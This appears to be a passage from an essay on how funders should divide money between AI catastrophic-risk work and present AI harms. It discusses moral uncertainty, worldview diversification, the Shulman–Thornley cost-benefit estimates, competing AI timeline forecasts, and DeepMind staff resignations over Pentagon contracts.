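A funder may be unsure which moral view is right. Suppose it gives strong longtermism only a 10 percent chance of being true, but on that view a dollar for catastrophic risk does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar for present harms. If the funder multiplies the two figures, a dollar for catastrophic risk still has 100 times the expected value, even if every other view gives it no value. Moral uncertainty protects funding for present harms only if the funder doesn't let the view with the largest numbers override the rest. Some philosophers have proposed a "moral parliament", in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates bargain with one another.

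Worldview diversification applies a similar idea to grants. A funder sets aside part of its budget for each set of moral and factual beliefs it finds plausible, and only then looks for the best project within each part. If it found strong longtermism and concern for social justice equally plausible, it could give each $50 million. A larger estimate of the future population would change how the funder spent the longtermist half, but not the size of the other half.

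Coefficient has long described its own giving in these terms, which helps explain why it funds both AI safety and malaria prevention. But the method may not help the AI ethics community. If a funder spends the money set aside for people alive today wherever it saves the most lives per dollar, it will buy bednets before it funds investigations of biased welfare software. Present AI harms get a secure share only if the funder accepts a worldview that ranks them near the top, for instance one in which unjust treatment is worse than an equal harm caused by bad luck.

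The method also assumes that the funder can keep to its split even when its own expected-value calculations favor one side. A committed longtermist will see the $50 million for social justice as a terrible waste. Someone also has to decide what counts as a separate worldview, and a view's supporters could double its budget by persuading the funder to treat it as two. Still, of all these ways to keep "both", this one best fits the rejoinder, because it requires the funder to state in advance a share that critics can check.

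### The case for safety without the far future

Many people who want more spending on AI safety don't rely on strong longtermism. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, think the longtermist argument goes too far to guide a democracy. It could justify policies voters wouldn't accept, such as cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents would rebuild civilisation after a disaster.

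They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. AI safety and governance would take no more than about $10 billion of this. They assume that the whole programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and then work out what that is worth:

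1. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
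5. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The programme is worth its cost even if we give future generations no weight. By the same figures, it would not be worthwhile for living Americans if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic, but that figure is their own judgement.

Their method leaves more room for addressing both present harms and catastrophic risks than the earlier calculations do, because it sets a threshold instead of picking a winner. A government that funds everything whose benefits exceed its costs can pay for tests on frontier models and for inspections of hiring software. A rule on biased software could meet that threshold even if it did less good per dollar than preventing extinction. The government would still have to put a monetary value on discrimination,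 which is harder than putting one on a death, and legislators' time would remain limited.

A funder with a fixed budget can't avoid ranking the two so easily, even if it counts only people alive today. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate. If $1 billion could prevent extinction in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen, it would save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people alive today. At $125 a life, that would save 32 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. If returns to spending on each cause were logarithmic, the funder would give present causes about 3 percent of its budget.

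This is still far from an even split, even though the calculation includes no unborn people. A high enough estimate of the near-term danger can therefore produce much the same imbalance as longtermism, which critics who blame longtermism alone overlook. The estimate of what money can achieve matters just as much. If $1 billion prevented the disaster in only one case out of 10,000, the cost would rise to $12,500 a life, and bednets would be the better choice.

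Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion about people who count only those who exist or will exist anyway. For them, he wrote, extinction would mainly cut about 40 years from each living person's life, which puts it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would be very important but "not completely dominating". Leaving out future generations can also weaken the case for caution by giving people a reason to hurry. Bostrom noted that if people alive today had some chance of living to enjoy vastly better technology, they would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first.

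### Forecasts of very fast progress

How soon powerful AI arrives affects whose lives are at stake. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published for the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

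Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself may account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check. The forecasts also change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

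On the same day in November, Kapoor and colleagues gave reasons to expect slower effects. They agree that AI will keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. AI may speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also argue that AI does much better on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is good evidence of what the agents could do at the time, but much weaker evidence of what agents will be able to do by the end of 2027.

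A funder can't resolve the disagreement by averaging the two views. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that it is hard to find a middle ground between their position and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. The two views differ on how AI changes the world, not only on when. That gives the funder a reason to treat them as separate worldviews and pay for some work that would be valuable under each.

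If Lifland and colleagues are right, the case for urgent safety work hardly depends on longtermism, because nearly everyone now alive would face the danger. But a forecast that AI will soon be very capable doesn't establish that it will kill people. That claim requires separate evidence about whether companies can control such systems.

Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon also matter for workers. AI that can do all white-collar work could leave many people unemployed, whether or not it ever escapes control, so a funder who believed the forecast would have reason to spend more on addressing unemployment as well as extinction risk. The AI Futures Project mainly asks for a pause or slowdown in development, which would also allow more time to change labour law and wouldn't require anyone to cancel a grant for work on present harms.

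Someone might still propose dealing with catastrophe first and present harms afterward. This is reasonable if the crisis ends in 2028. But if the expected date keeps moving later, people refused loans or benefits by faulty software could wait indefinitely for help, and money spent on them later wouldn't give back the years they had lost.

### Caring about both while ranking one first

People follow a ranking when they must choose, but they can still care about what it ranks lower. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. Kanchwala reports in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* that Turner said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the agreement from inside the company and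 accuses powerful people and institutions of breaking their promises on AI ethics under pressure.

A researcher in Turner's position could believe that extinction matters a thousand times more than surveillance and still resign, because refusing to take part in something wrong is different from deciding that stopping it is the best use of one's career. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this, since they accept that some acts, such as torture, may be forbidden no matter how much is at stake. A strict maximiser would ask whether staying at DeepMind would do more to prevent extinction than resigning.

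Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the same company over its military contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her reasons with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". People with opposite rankings can evidently refuse the same work. Such refusals can show real concern for both present harms and catastrophic risks, and critics are wrong to treat a strict ranking as proof of indifference. But they do little to settle how a budget should be divided. An engineer can resign without taking money from anything else, while a funder who ranks extinction first still has to decide how much to leave for people affected by lower-ranked problems.

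### Whether the critics' priorities are any different

Critics of the AI safety community could undo a commitment to both just as completely. Emily Bender and her co-authors think there is almost no evidence for doom scenarios. If the chance of catastrophe is practically zero, then so is the expected value of preventing it, and all of the money should go to present harms. Anyone who thinks society must repair existing injustices before it prepares for hypothetical ones reaches the same conclusion without calculating expected value, because there will always be some injustice left to repair.

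When the calculation counts only people alive today, a small change in the estimated risk can reverse the answer. If $1 billion still prevents disaster in 1 percent of cases, AI safety and bednets are equally effective when the chance of extinction within a decade is about 0.3 percent. If returns are constant, a funder who puts the chance at 0.4 percent should give everything to AI safety, and one who puts it at 0.2 percent should give it nothing. Nobody can estimate the danger that precisely, so both sides have good reason to distrust any method that moves the whole budget at a single threshold.

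Critics who accept some catastrophic risk, as Gary Marcus does, have more room for compromise. When critics ask for a commitment to "both" to come with money, staff and access, they are in effect asking for shares that don't depend on which cause has the highest estimated expected value. To be consistent, they would have to offer the same to the AI safety community wherever they control the budget. Humanity AI's open call, for instance, has no category for preventing a loss of control over AI. Humanity AI is entitled to specialise, but so is Coefficient's AI safety programme. The demand for fair shares applies more strongly to governments, because they spend everyone's money and can't send some of their citizens to another funder.
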